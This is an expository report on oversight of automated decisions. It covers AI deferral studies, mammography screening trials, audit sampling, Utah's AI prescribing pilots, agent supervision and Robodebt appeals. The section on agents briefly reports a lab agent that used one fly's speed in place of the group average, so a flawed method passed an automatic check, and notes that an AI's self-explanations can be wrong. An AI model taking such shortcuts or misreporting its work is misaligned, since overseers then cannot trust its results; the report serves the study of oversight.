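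These results support hiding the machine's answer, but they also show that people may add little. Participants and the model tended to struggle with the same photographs. Without the model's answer, people got 66.3% right where the model had been right and 50.5% where it had been wrong. The model was right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. If participants had judged all of those photographs with the same two accuracy rates, they would have got about 60% right, hardly more than the model.

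The same kind of message had a worse effect in a medical study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 259 American clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of the three, or none. The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For six more, some clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For others, the system replaced the wrong predictions, along with a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you".

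The results below cover the conditions for which the system would hide its prediction.

| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but it did not prevent the missed treatments. Some clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. The predictions on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Jabbour and colleagues note that in these patients a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

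The researchers knew the right answers and used them to choose which predictions to hide. A real system would be worse at choosing, so the test favored deferral. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only 2 points among those who had. Training might help, but the experienced clinicians also differed in other ways, such as age and profession.

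The message appeared in different contexts in the wildlife and medical studies. In the wildlife study, there was only one question about each photograph, so when the system deferred, it left nothing answered. In the medical study, the system answered some questions about a patient and left others open. Benefits software often works like the medical system, checking income, residence and household size separately. If it marks two as satisfactory and leaves the third blank, a caseworker may well assume that the third is satisfactory too.

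The mix of deferred cases can also affect people. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that deferral methods pass on a disproportionate share of rare cases. In its chest X-ray data, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Three methods that each deferred a tenth of all images passed on between 38% and 48% of the images with a collapsed lung. This may seem desirable, since rare conditions are often the ones that need a doctor.

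But deferral also gives people an unusual mix of cases. In an experiment with 226 people, Pesenti and colleagues asked each participant to classify 150 deferred pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when nine-tenths were. They did worse on whichever type was more common, whereas baggage screeners tend to miss rare items. Perhaps people expect a mixture and start to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. The participants were amateurs and got no feedback, so trained staff may do better. Telling reviewers that the mix is uneven would be a simple precaution.

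Some evidence is more encouraging. According to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, Patrick Hemmer and colleagues found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest randomised test of using software to direct human attention to riskier cases comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the trial, called MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to normal screening or to screening with AI.

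The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. It never cleared a scan by itself, so the trial tested how to allocate radiologists, not whether the AI could replace them.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
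| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the 12% drop in cancers between screenings was not, with a confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it succeeded. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it.

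Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Many of the additional cancers would probably have been found later. Finding them early may save lives, though some might never have caused harm. The European paper's expert panel thinks a real benefit is likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Comparing deaths with and without AI would settle the question, but that takes many more years.

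The lessons for other kinds of oversight depend on which part of the system produced the gains. The workload clearly fell because of routing, since most scans lost their second reader. Removing a reader cannot by itself increase the number of cancers found, so the higher sensitivity probably came from the AI's help with detection, or from radiologists looking harder at scans they knew to be high-risk. The trial cannot separate these effects because it compared the whole package with normal screening. Separating them would take further groups, with only routing or only help with detection.

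Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to isolating the software's own assessment. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, so they could not have anchored on it during their first reading. If the AI's score passed a threshold, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This procedure worked better than conventional reading.

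Germany's PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, is closer to everyday practice. It covers about 460,000 women in a programme in which two radiologists read each scan independently. The AI software labelled scans that it classified as normal with high confidence. A "safety net" alert appeared if a radiologist called a scan normal when the software had rated it highly suspicious. Screening with AI found about 18% more cancers per 1,000 women, without recalling more women for further tests.

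PRAIM kept two readers for every scan, so its higher detection rate cannot come from allocating readers the way MASAI did. This makes it more likely that help with detection also explains much of MASAI's gain in Sweden. But PRAIM's German radiologists chose when to use the software, and the researchers had to adjust statistically for differences between the scans. MASAI is therefore stronger evidence that AI caused the improvement, while PRAIM suggests that a similar improvement is possible across many ordinary clinics.

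Neither study shows that routing would work as well in a benefits office. Radiologists are specialists who can examine the scan themselves, and biopsies and later diagnoses reveal many of their mistakes.

### Errors that never reach a person

MASAI's routing also depends on the software giving dangerous scans a high score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested two versions of the same product, including the one used in MASAI, on past Norwegian scans. For cancers that appeared between screenings, only about 45% of the earlier scans had received the top score. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of these scans would have gone to one reader instead of two. Some of the cancers may have been invisible or not yet there when the scans were taken, so a second reader would not have found them all.

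When a system decides its confident cases alone, nobody reviews the errors among them. To reduce these errors, an agency has to raise the confidence threshold, which also sends more correct decisions to people. The agency can find out how many confident errors remain only by checking a random sample of the cases the system still decides alone.

Thresholds also go out of date. If the rules for a benefit change, or more claimants start earning money through apps, a system may still report 95% confidence in cases it now gets right only 80% of the time. Software updates can have a similar effect. In the Norwegian study, the older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. That was an improvement, but the same score no longer selected the same scans. An agency would need to recheck its threshold after every update.

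Confident errors may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose that 80 of the 800 cases the model keeps in the earlier example come from a small minority, and that 12 of its 20 errors are among those 80. The error rate is then 15% for the minority and about 1% for everyone else, although the model is right in 97.5% of the 800 cases. A separate threshold for each group could reduce the gap, but the agency would need to know who belongs to which group, and treating the groups differently may raise legal problems.

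### When nobody learns the right answer

All the methods that rely on estimated accuracy need past cases with reliable answers, and no such answers exist for rejected job applicants or detained defendants. Outcomes for the people who were hired or released are not enough, because those people differ from the ones who were rejected or detained.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes using agreement among experts as a partial substitute. The method estimates which cases experts would consistently decide the same way. In one version, the system makes no recommendation in those cases and specialises in the others, where it learns from observed outcomes. This makes sense if the experts agree because they know something the recorded outcomes leave out. But recruiters may also agree because they share a prejudice, and the method cannot distinguish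 the two without an independent standard. If prejudice is the reason, the system would hand over to recruiters the applicants they judge unfairly.

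## What can people check when there are too many decisions to review?

When a system makes too many decisions for staff to read, people can still check a random sample of them, the records behind them and the limits on what the system may do. These checks remain necessary when the system routes doubtful cases to staff, because staff do not see the errors it makes with high confidence. Sampling shows how often the system goes wrong and in what way, but it cannot protect every claimant, which is the purpose of reviewing each case.

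### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an agency examines 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors. The system may still make some that the sample happened to miss. If it gets a share p of its decisions wrong, the chance that n random decisions are all correct is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate, which is approximately

3/n

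If a check of 300 decisions finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. For a system that makes a million decisions a year, that means up to 10,000 could be wrong. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the agency would need to check 3,000 decisions and find no errors. A single error among the original 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

An agency learns about as much from a random sample of 300 cases when its system makes a million decisions as when it makes 10,000. The number of cases people review therefore need not grow as the agency automates more decisions.

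The formula assumes that the reviewer spots every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only 40% of errors, a clean sample of 300 is compatible with an error rate of 2.5%. Sampled cases therefore need far more time than routine review allows, and ideally fresh evidence, such as the new household interviews that SNAP auditors conduct. The cases must also be chosen at random. Checking complaints and odd-looking files is a good way to find errors, but it doesn't show how common errors are. The result holds only while the software and the mix of claimants stay the same.

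### Small groups need their own samples

A random sample of 500 will contain only about 10 people from a group that makes up 2% of claimants. If all 10 decisions are correct, the error rate for that group could still be as high as 26%. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so small a sample.) The agency could therefore declare the system accurate even if one in five of the group's decisions were wrong.

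The usual solution is oversampling, which means making the group a larger share of the sample than it is of all claimants. Suppose the group makes up 2% of claimants, and the agency draws 300 cases from it and 300 from everyone else. It finds 30 errors in the group and six elsewhere, which are error rates of 10% and 2%. Combining the samples would give a misleading overall rate of 6%, because the group makes up half the sample. Weighting each rate by the true share of claimants it applies to gives about 2.2%.

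Oversampling works only for groups that somebody thought of in advance. An agency might sample by age and nationality and never notice that its software fails people with two employers.

### People outside the sample

If a system makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, a random sample of 500 decisions will contain about 25 errors. Even a reviewer who catches every error in the sample will leave about 475 uncorrected.

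Sampling can help those 475 people only if it helps the agency find what caused the errors. Perhaps 15 of the 25 errors arose because the software read monthly pay as weekly pay. The agency can then search for everyone with monthly pay slips, reopen their cases and fix the software. To do so, it needs records of what information the system used, which version was running and how it reached each result. The other 10 errors may have nothing in common, in which case the agency has no way to search for similar ones.

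### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying out a gradual move from full review to sampling. In October 2026, the state began letting an app from the start-up Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, a physician reviews the prescriptions after the app issues them. Physicians then check only a sample. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that they check at least 10% once a month, but KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes the sampling as weekly.

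The pilot also relies on limits that work even if no one spots an error. The app can choose from only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the app may treat only adults with mild or moderate acne who are not pregnant. The company must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

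The number of patients at each step roughly indicates what that step could prove. The table assumes that every reviewed prescription was correct, and includes two sample sizes from Utah's separate prescription-refill pilots.

| Prescriptions reviewed | Error rate could still be | Chance of meeting at least one case of a problem that affects 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
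| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |

A 3% error rate may be tolerable if an error means a second-best acne cream that the patient can stop using, but it would be alarming for a heart drug. A regulator therefore needs to decide in advance how many errors of each severity it will accept. A rare but serious reaction would probably not appear among 500 patients, and a physician could not detect it by reading the prescription. Finding it takes follow-up with patients, and Nolla has weekly check-ins, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

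The two reductions in oversight require different evidence. When physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, some patients will receive a wrong one before anybody corrects it, so the early results should show that errors are rare and reversible. When physicians stop reviewing every prescription afterwards, they will never see some errors, and warnings will come mainly from patients and pharmacists. The state could test how reliably patients and pharmacists raise concerns while physicians still review everything, by counting how many of the errors physicians find had already led one of them to do so.

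### Pass marks and what they measure

A tool in Utah's clinical pilots ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians before oversight loosens, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Legion Health, whose AI refills psychiatric medication, the office requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians review in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards.

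The first threshold allows at most four disagreements. A tool that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run would still pass about one time in eight. It would almost certainly fail the check on the next 1,000 requests, but by then its refills would be reaching pharmacies before a physician had seen them.

The older pilot, run by the company Doctronic, covers refills of nearly 200 common drugs. Its original terms, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), included agreement with physicians as a benchmark but set no target for it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, a rate that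 would fall well short of Legion's target.

The 91% agreement rate is hard to interpret, however. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review, so some of the disagreement was between doctors. If the second physician reviewed only disputed cases, the rate could only go up, because nobody would have rechecked the cases where the first physician agreed with the AI. Physicians also judged only 69% of the AI's referrals to a doctor appropriate. Needless referrals waste time but are much less dangerous than wrong renewals, so a regulator should count the two separately.

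About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that the disagreements Doctronic had analysed ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Even a small risk needs some benefit to justify it, such as fewer patients running out of medicine.

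Agreement can also be high because physicians who start from the AI's decision accept it too readily. The physicians who reviewed Doctronic's cases worked with the company, but the state has since begun an independent review. For Nolla, a physician chosen by Utah's medical licensing board will oversee the reviews. A stronger test would have physicians decide some cases without seeing the AI's answer.

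Utah has already had to correct a sampling problem. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 cases in total, little more than one for each of the 192 drugs on its list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications before that group can advance. It also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list. The licensing board had protested that nobody consulted it about the pilot and that patients were at risk.

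### AI agents take many actions for one instruction

An AI agent is a system that turns a person's goal into a plan and carries it out with tools such as databases, e-mail or a web browser. A benefits agent might collect a claimant's records, write to an employer, calculate an award and start the payment, all from one instruction.

Reviewers who sample an agent's work should sample whole tasks, because a low error rate per step can still spoil many long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 50 steps, it will complete only about 60% of tasks without a mistake, assuming that mistakes are independent and the agent never corrects one. A reviewer who sampled single steps would find an error rate of 1% and miss that about 40% of tasks contained a mistake.

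But the log of a whole task can take a long time to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. To answer this simple question, the agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

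Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. They divide oversight into steering before the work, monitoring during it and auditing afterward.

Auditors need to check an agent's steps as well as its result, because a faulty method can produce an acceptable answer. In one case, a laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed, then average those figures across all the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The team found the shortcut only by tracing the agent's steps. Similarly, a benefits agent could read only one of three pay slips and still correctly approve a claim,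 but the same shortcut could lead to a wrong decision on a claim where the pay slips differ.

Monitoring an agent as it works is harder, because people have to understand the log while it is still growing. Passi and Singh recommend showing them a few informative signs instead of everything. A researcher in the laboratory checked one analysis by plotting the positions of a walking fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate unless something has already gone wrong. The check takes seconds, but it can miss subtler faults. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks normal.

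Steering includes restricting which files an agent can open, setting a budget, requiring approval for certain actions and agreeing on a plan. It can prevent errors that nobody would have time to catch later, but only if the person anticipates them. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about how much to specify. An agent with sparse instructions has to guess at the method, but writing very detailed ones can take so much work that delegating is no longer worthwhile.

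### How software developers supervise agents

Software developers have more experience with agents than people in most professions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers rarely watched agents at work. They put their effort into setting limits, drafting plans with the agent and reviewing the finished code. Many broke large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately, which probably made it less risky to leave the agents unwatched. When an agent went off course, one developer found it easier to stop and start again than to redirect it. Corrections also gave developers more to review, because an agent asked to fix one fault might change other parts of the code.

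Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four shortcuts in reviewing code. Developers assumed that an agent had followed its plan, treated passed tests as proof that the code worked, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier. Others were much stricter when the code was part of a larger system, and one approved every line.

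Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything. That seems fair for a prototype. For decisions about people, an organisation should first find out how often each shortcut fails, for example by comparing the plan with what the agent did in a random sample of finished tasks. The interviews cannot measure those failure rates. The developers also mostly delegated small tasks, and longer ones may well be harder to supervise.

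### Asking permission

Many agents can pause and ask a person to approve an action. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how often developers approved these requests. An approval rate alone would not show how careful the developers were, just as the 95% agreement rate did not show how careful Spanish police were. To find out, an organisation would have to know which requests were harmful and count how many of those the reviewer refused.

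Asking people for approval less often may help. If an agent asks before opening each file, its user will probably stop reading the requests. An organisation could let the agent read files freely within a restricted folder and have it ask only before actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or stopping a payment.

The EDPS proposes that when people rely heavily on a system that only makes recommendations, the organisation should presume the system is operating autonomously and apply effective oversight accordingly. The same presumption would suit agents. If staff approve nearly all of an agent's requests without reading them, the organisation should choose the agent's permissions as if nobody reviewed those requests.

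### Duties for builders and deployers

Passi and Singh argue that users cannot do all this alone and that, without help, they may become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little control over. They want the companies that build agents to let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it, to provide clear controls and explain what they do, and to adapt the amount of detail to the user and the task. An expert on a high-stakes task may need the full record, while alerts and summaries may be more useful to a novice.

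Before buying an agent, organisations would have to secure access to logs and the right to an independent assessment. They would also define in advance what counts as an incident and name the people who can stop an agent, withdraw its passwords or order a task rerun. Those people would need time and training. Teams and the organisation as a whole would have review procedures, so that oversight did not depend on whoever was using the agent.

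The fieldwork supports the diagnosis better than the remedies, since Passi and Singh did not test whether any of these measures help people catch more errors. An organisation still needs access to logs to audit the agent's steps. The logs should record the agent's actions, not just its own account of them. Passi and Singh warn that an AI model's explanation of its behaviour can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

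### Software that checks software

Another way to cope with volume is to have a second system check the first. Doctronic's plan includes a language model that reviews every patient interaction. An automated checker does not get tired and can cover the decisions that a human sample leaves out. It can also make human review more worthwhile by concentrating the errors in a smaller set of decisions.

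Like a second human reviewer, an automated checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose a system makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, and 300 of them come from misreading one type of document. The checker misreads those documents in the same way and misses all 300 errors. It catches 90% of the other 200 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct decisions.

| | Checker flags | Checker passes | Total |
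|---|---|---|---|
| System wrong | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| System right | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 655 | 9,345 | 10,000 |

Staff now have 655 cases to review instead of 10,000, and more than a quarter of the 655 are real errors. But the checker has caught only 36% of all errors. If it had been tested only on errors outside its blind spot, its measured catch rate would have been 90%.

Agreement between two such systems is therefore weak evidence. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two different agents the same task and felt more confident when their answers matched. Software tests have the same weakness if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests, because a misunderstanding of the task can end up in both.

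A checker is more likely to catch errors the first system missed if it uses different information, such as the tax office's record instead of the claimant's pay slip. Simple fixed rules can also catch errors, for example by confirming that the items in a calculation add up to the total. A language model from another company may be a less independent checker than it seems if it was trained on similar data.

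People should also keep reviewing a random sample of the decisions that the checker passes. In the example, a sample of 300 from those 9,345 decisions would contain about 10 errors, nearly all from the document that both systems misread.

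## Can affected people correct errors by challenging decisions?

Affected people can correct errors by challenging decisions, and they have a great advantage over reviewers because they know their own circumstances. But many people who receive a wrong decision never challenge it, and a successful challenge usually corrects only the challenger's own case. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, ran for years after a tribunal began ruling against its method.

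### Building challenges into the system

European data protection law gives people the right to contest some fully automated decisions and have a person intervene, and UK law has a similar right of challenge. In *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019), Marco Almada discusses weaknesses of such rights. It is unclear whether these rights cover only decisions with no human involvement or every decision that software effectively shapes. People who clearly have the right may lack the information to use it, and the person who intervenes may add their own biases.

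Almada proposes contestability by design, which makes the possibility of challenge a requirement at each stage of a system's life. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that Almada wants users and third parties, at a minimum, to be able to obtain human intervention effectively. Including third parties lets a charity or relative act for someone who cannot manage an appeal.

To challenge an automated decision effectively, people need to be told that software was involved, receive reasons specific to their case, and be able to submit facts the system lacked. The reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, and there must be a way for successful challenges to change the system. Most of these safeguards are hard to add once the system is in use. For example, a benefits office cannot explain a decision from last year if its software did not store the data and software version used to make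 it.

Notice is the easiest to provide, yet the EDPS warns that people may not know a decision about them was automated. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, recommended that Australian departments explain their automated decision-making in plain language on their websites and give people a clear path to review. It also recommended that departments make the business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts could examine them.

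*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) proposes a scale with more than 20 weighted criteria. The scale could help an agency compare products, but a weighted total can hide the lack of an essential feature. For example, even excellent explanations can't replace a reviewer who can change the decision.

Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, raises the worry that human review of challenges could be too much work. If people challenged 2% of a million decisions and each review took an hour, the agency would need about 12 full-time staff for a year (20,000 hours), which a national benefits agency could probably afford. The cost rises if the system makes more mistakes, which gives the agency a reason to fix them.

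### Reasons that a person can use

An accurate explanation of a decision can give a person no grounds for challenging it. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income were €300 a month higher. The applicant learns how to qualify in the future, but not whether the refusal was a mistake.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestability. Recourse assumes that the decision was right and shows the person how to get a different one, while contestability assumes that it may be wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it. They show that common explanation methods, even when combined with sound intuitions about lending, reveal only that the model errs somewhere near the person's case. That error may not affect the person's own decision.

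They argue that other evidence should persuade decision-makers, by their own standards, to reverse a decision. The simplest such evidence is an error in the data, such as a court judgment against someone else with the same name. People need to see their data to find such an error, and they need to run the model with the corrected value to learn whether the error mattered. People can also present facts that the system never used. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student could show earlier drafts.

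Freiesleben and colleagues' third ground is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models give different predictions for the same person. Suppose a bank could have used any of 100 such models, and 70 of them would lead to an applicant's refusal and 30 to approval. Whichever answer the applicant's data support, at least 30 models are wrong. If the bank in effect picked its model at random, there was at least a 30% chance that it picked a wrong one.

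This shows that luck played a part in the refusal, but not that the refusal was wrong. The same figures would give more reason to doubt an approval. A bank could reasonably respond by having someone examine the file instead of granting the loan.

Explanations are more useful when the complaint is discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues mostly set aside. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how many points a rejected applicant lost because of information that stands in for a protected characteristic. If the applicant would have advanced without that loss, the explanation itself shows what was wrong with the decision. However, the applicant depends on the employer to run the audit and share the result.

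*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the information that justifies using a model on a population may differ from the information one person needs to understand and challenge a decision. If an official made the final decision, the person also needs to know how the official used the model's recommendation.

### What people say they need

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors. Each participant read a fictional letter in which their city told them that their home was an illegal holiday rental and that AI had helped detect it. The researchers based the fictional AI system on one that Amsterdam had designed but not used. They gave participants an information sheet that listed how much each factor had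 raised the risk score (for example, "Street code +3.87").

All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, which the list of factors did not explain. One asked for the concrete reasoning and added, "Don't give me these numbers." Participants who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the model worked because they could not see how to use the information. Those with experience in AI fairness wanted to question the model and its development. A single explanation therefore suits few people, and participants liked the idea of a short account of their case with more detail for those who want it.

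Participants also wanted to talk to a person, preferably one who understood AI, and many wanted help from an independent third party. However, they were responding to an imagined case, and none of them tried to overturn a real decision. People who own a home to rent out may also find officials easier to deal with than many benefit claimants do.

Research on procedural justice supports giving people a new reviewer when they appeal. According to *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), people regard an appeal as less fair when the original decision-maker hears it, and being able to correct or appeal a decision makes its outcome seem fairer. But a process can seem fair and still leave errors in place. The European guidance summarised in PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller* requires a reviewer who has the authority and ability to change the decision and who assesses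 all the relevant data, including anything new the person provides.

New information can also make a decision more accurate, since a claimant's bank statement can settle a question that rereading the same file cannot. Sarra (2020) similarly argues in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that the right to contest is more than a right to human intervention or to object generally to the outcome.

### What appeal figures can and cannot show

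Many people do not appeal even when they can. *Designing for Contestation* describes Sarah Myers West's survey of people who had content removed by social media platforms. In the survey, 230 people had appealed and 245 had not. Some who had not appealed said they did not know how, or expected no reply. Even people who appealed reported that platforms told them about the option without explaining how to use it. People who answer such a survey are probably unusually motivated, so people may appeal a much smaller share of all removals.

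In Australia, people can ask an independent tribunal to reconsider many government decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reports that they lodged 9,068 cases against Services Australia, the benefits agency, between July 2023 and May 2024. Applications about benefits were free, and the agency's cases took a median of 16 weeks. These figures cover decisions by staff as well as software, and don't show how many cases succeeded.

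The success rate of appeals would not show how often the agency was wrong, because people choose whether to appeal. The table compares two invented systems that each make 10,000 decisions. In both examples, the tribunal always reaches the right answer.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 500 | 3,000 |
| Wrong decisions that people appeal | 100 | 300 |
| Correct decisions that people appeal | 50 | 150 |
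| Appeals that succeed | 67% | 67% |

Two-thirds of appeals succeed against both systems, although System B makes six times as many errors. If e is the error rate, w the share of wrong decisions that people appeal and r the share of correct decisions that they appeal, the success rate is

e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·r)

An agency usually knows the success rate but not w or r, so it cannot work out e. Successful appeals do give a minimum error rate, which is 1% for System A (100 errors) and 3% for System B (300 errors). To learn the true rate, the agency has to check a random sample of decisions.

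An agency's record at a real tribunal is an imperfect measure of how often its decisions are wrong. The Australian tribunal makes a fresh decision on all the evidence, including evidence the agency never had, so a reversal does not always mean that the agency misjudged the evidence it did have. If an agency settles its weakest cases before a hearing, its record will make its decisions look more accurate than they were.

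### How Robodebt survived its appeals

Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year, so Robodebt's software averaged the annual total across every fortnight. Suppose a student had no income for 13 fortnights while claiming benefits, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Averaging would give an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the student would appear to have been overpaid despite making a truthful claim. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that the method suited people with steady earnings but not those with irregular hours, especially students.

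The government then left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. They might have to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although nobody had warned them to keep the evidence. The Royal Commission called this unreasonable in a passage that Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

Some recipients went to the tribunal and won. *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that Terry Carney, a tribunal member for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that the debts had no legal force. He found that averaging was too weak as evidence and that recipients did not have to supply pay slips to avoid a debt. The department usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, but it never appealed a ruling that a robodebt was unlawful.

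Because the department did not appeal, the problem stayed hidden from the public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have taken the case to the tribunal's second tier, where the findings would have become public. The department accepted the result for one person and continued to use averaging for everyone else.

The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch had not read an important ruling. The manager told the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 per person a year. The Royal Commission found that the departments had no system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions, identifying legal principles in them or raising important cases with senior officials.

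In November 2019, about three years after the scheme drew heavy public criticism, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. By then it had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Even if each of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year had concerned a different person's robodebt, four years of decisions would have covered less than 14% of those people. Others may have complained to the department without going to the tribunal.

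A class action achieved what the individual appeals had not. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement in which the government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of refunds. The court said the government could have avoided much hardship by following the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing them so that a court could settle the law. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

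### From one case to everyone affected

After a successful challenge, how many other cases an agency should review depends on why the decision was wrong. If a clerk mistyped one person's income, correcting that file may be enough. If software misread a certain type of pay slip, the agency needs to find everyone who submitted one. Carney's rulings concerned the averaging method itself, so a single ruling gave the department reason to re-examine every debt that relied on it, without waiting for many appeals to succeed.

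The Royal Commission therefore recommended a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues. It also wanted the tribunal to publish important first-tier decisions on benefits, which would stop a department from keeping them out of public view by not appealing.

A later investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman suggests that this part of the remedy is still weak. Of four large agencies, only two could identify an agency-wide approach to learning from the tribunal, and none had made one public. The Ombudsman recommended quarterly reports to senior executives on how often the tribunal overturned decisions, what the cases had in common, and how many ended in settlement or withdrawal.

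Even with better reporting, an agency can disagree with the tribunal. In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services had recalculated some debts using a different way of spreading income over time. Two months later the department announced it would review the affected debts using its own interpretation of the law. The department may have had good legal arguments, but people with similar debts needed a court to decide between the two views.

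### The burden on people least able to appeal

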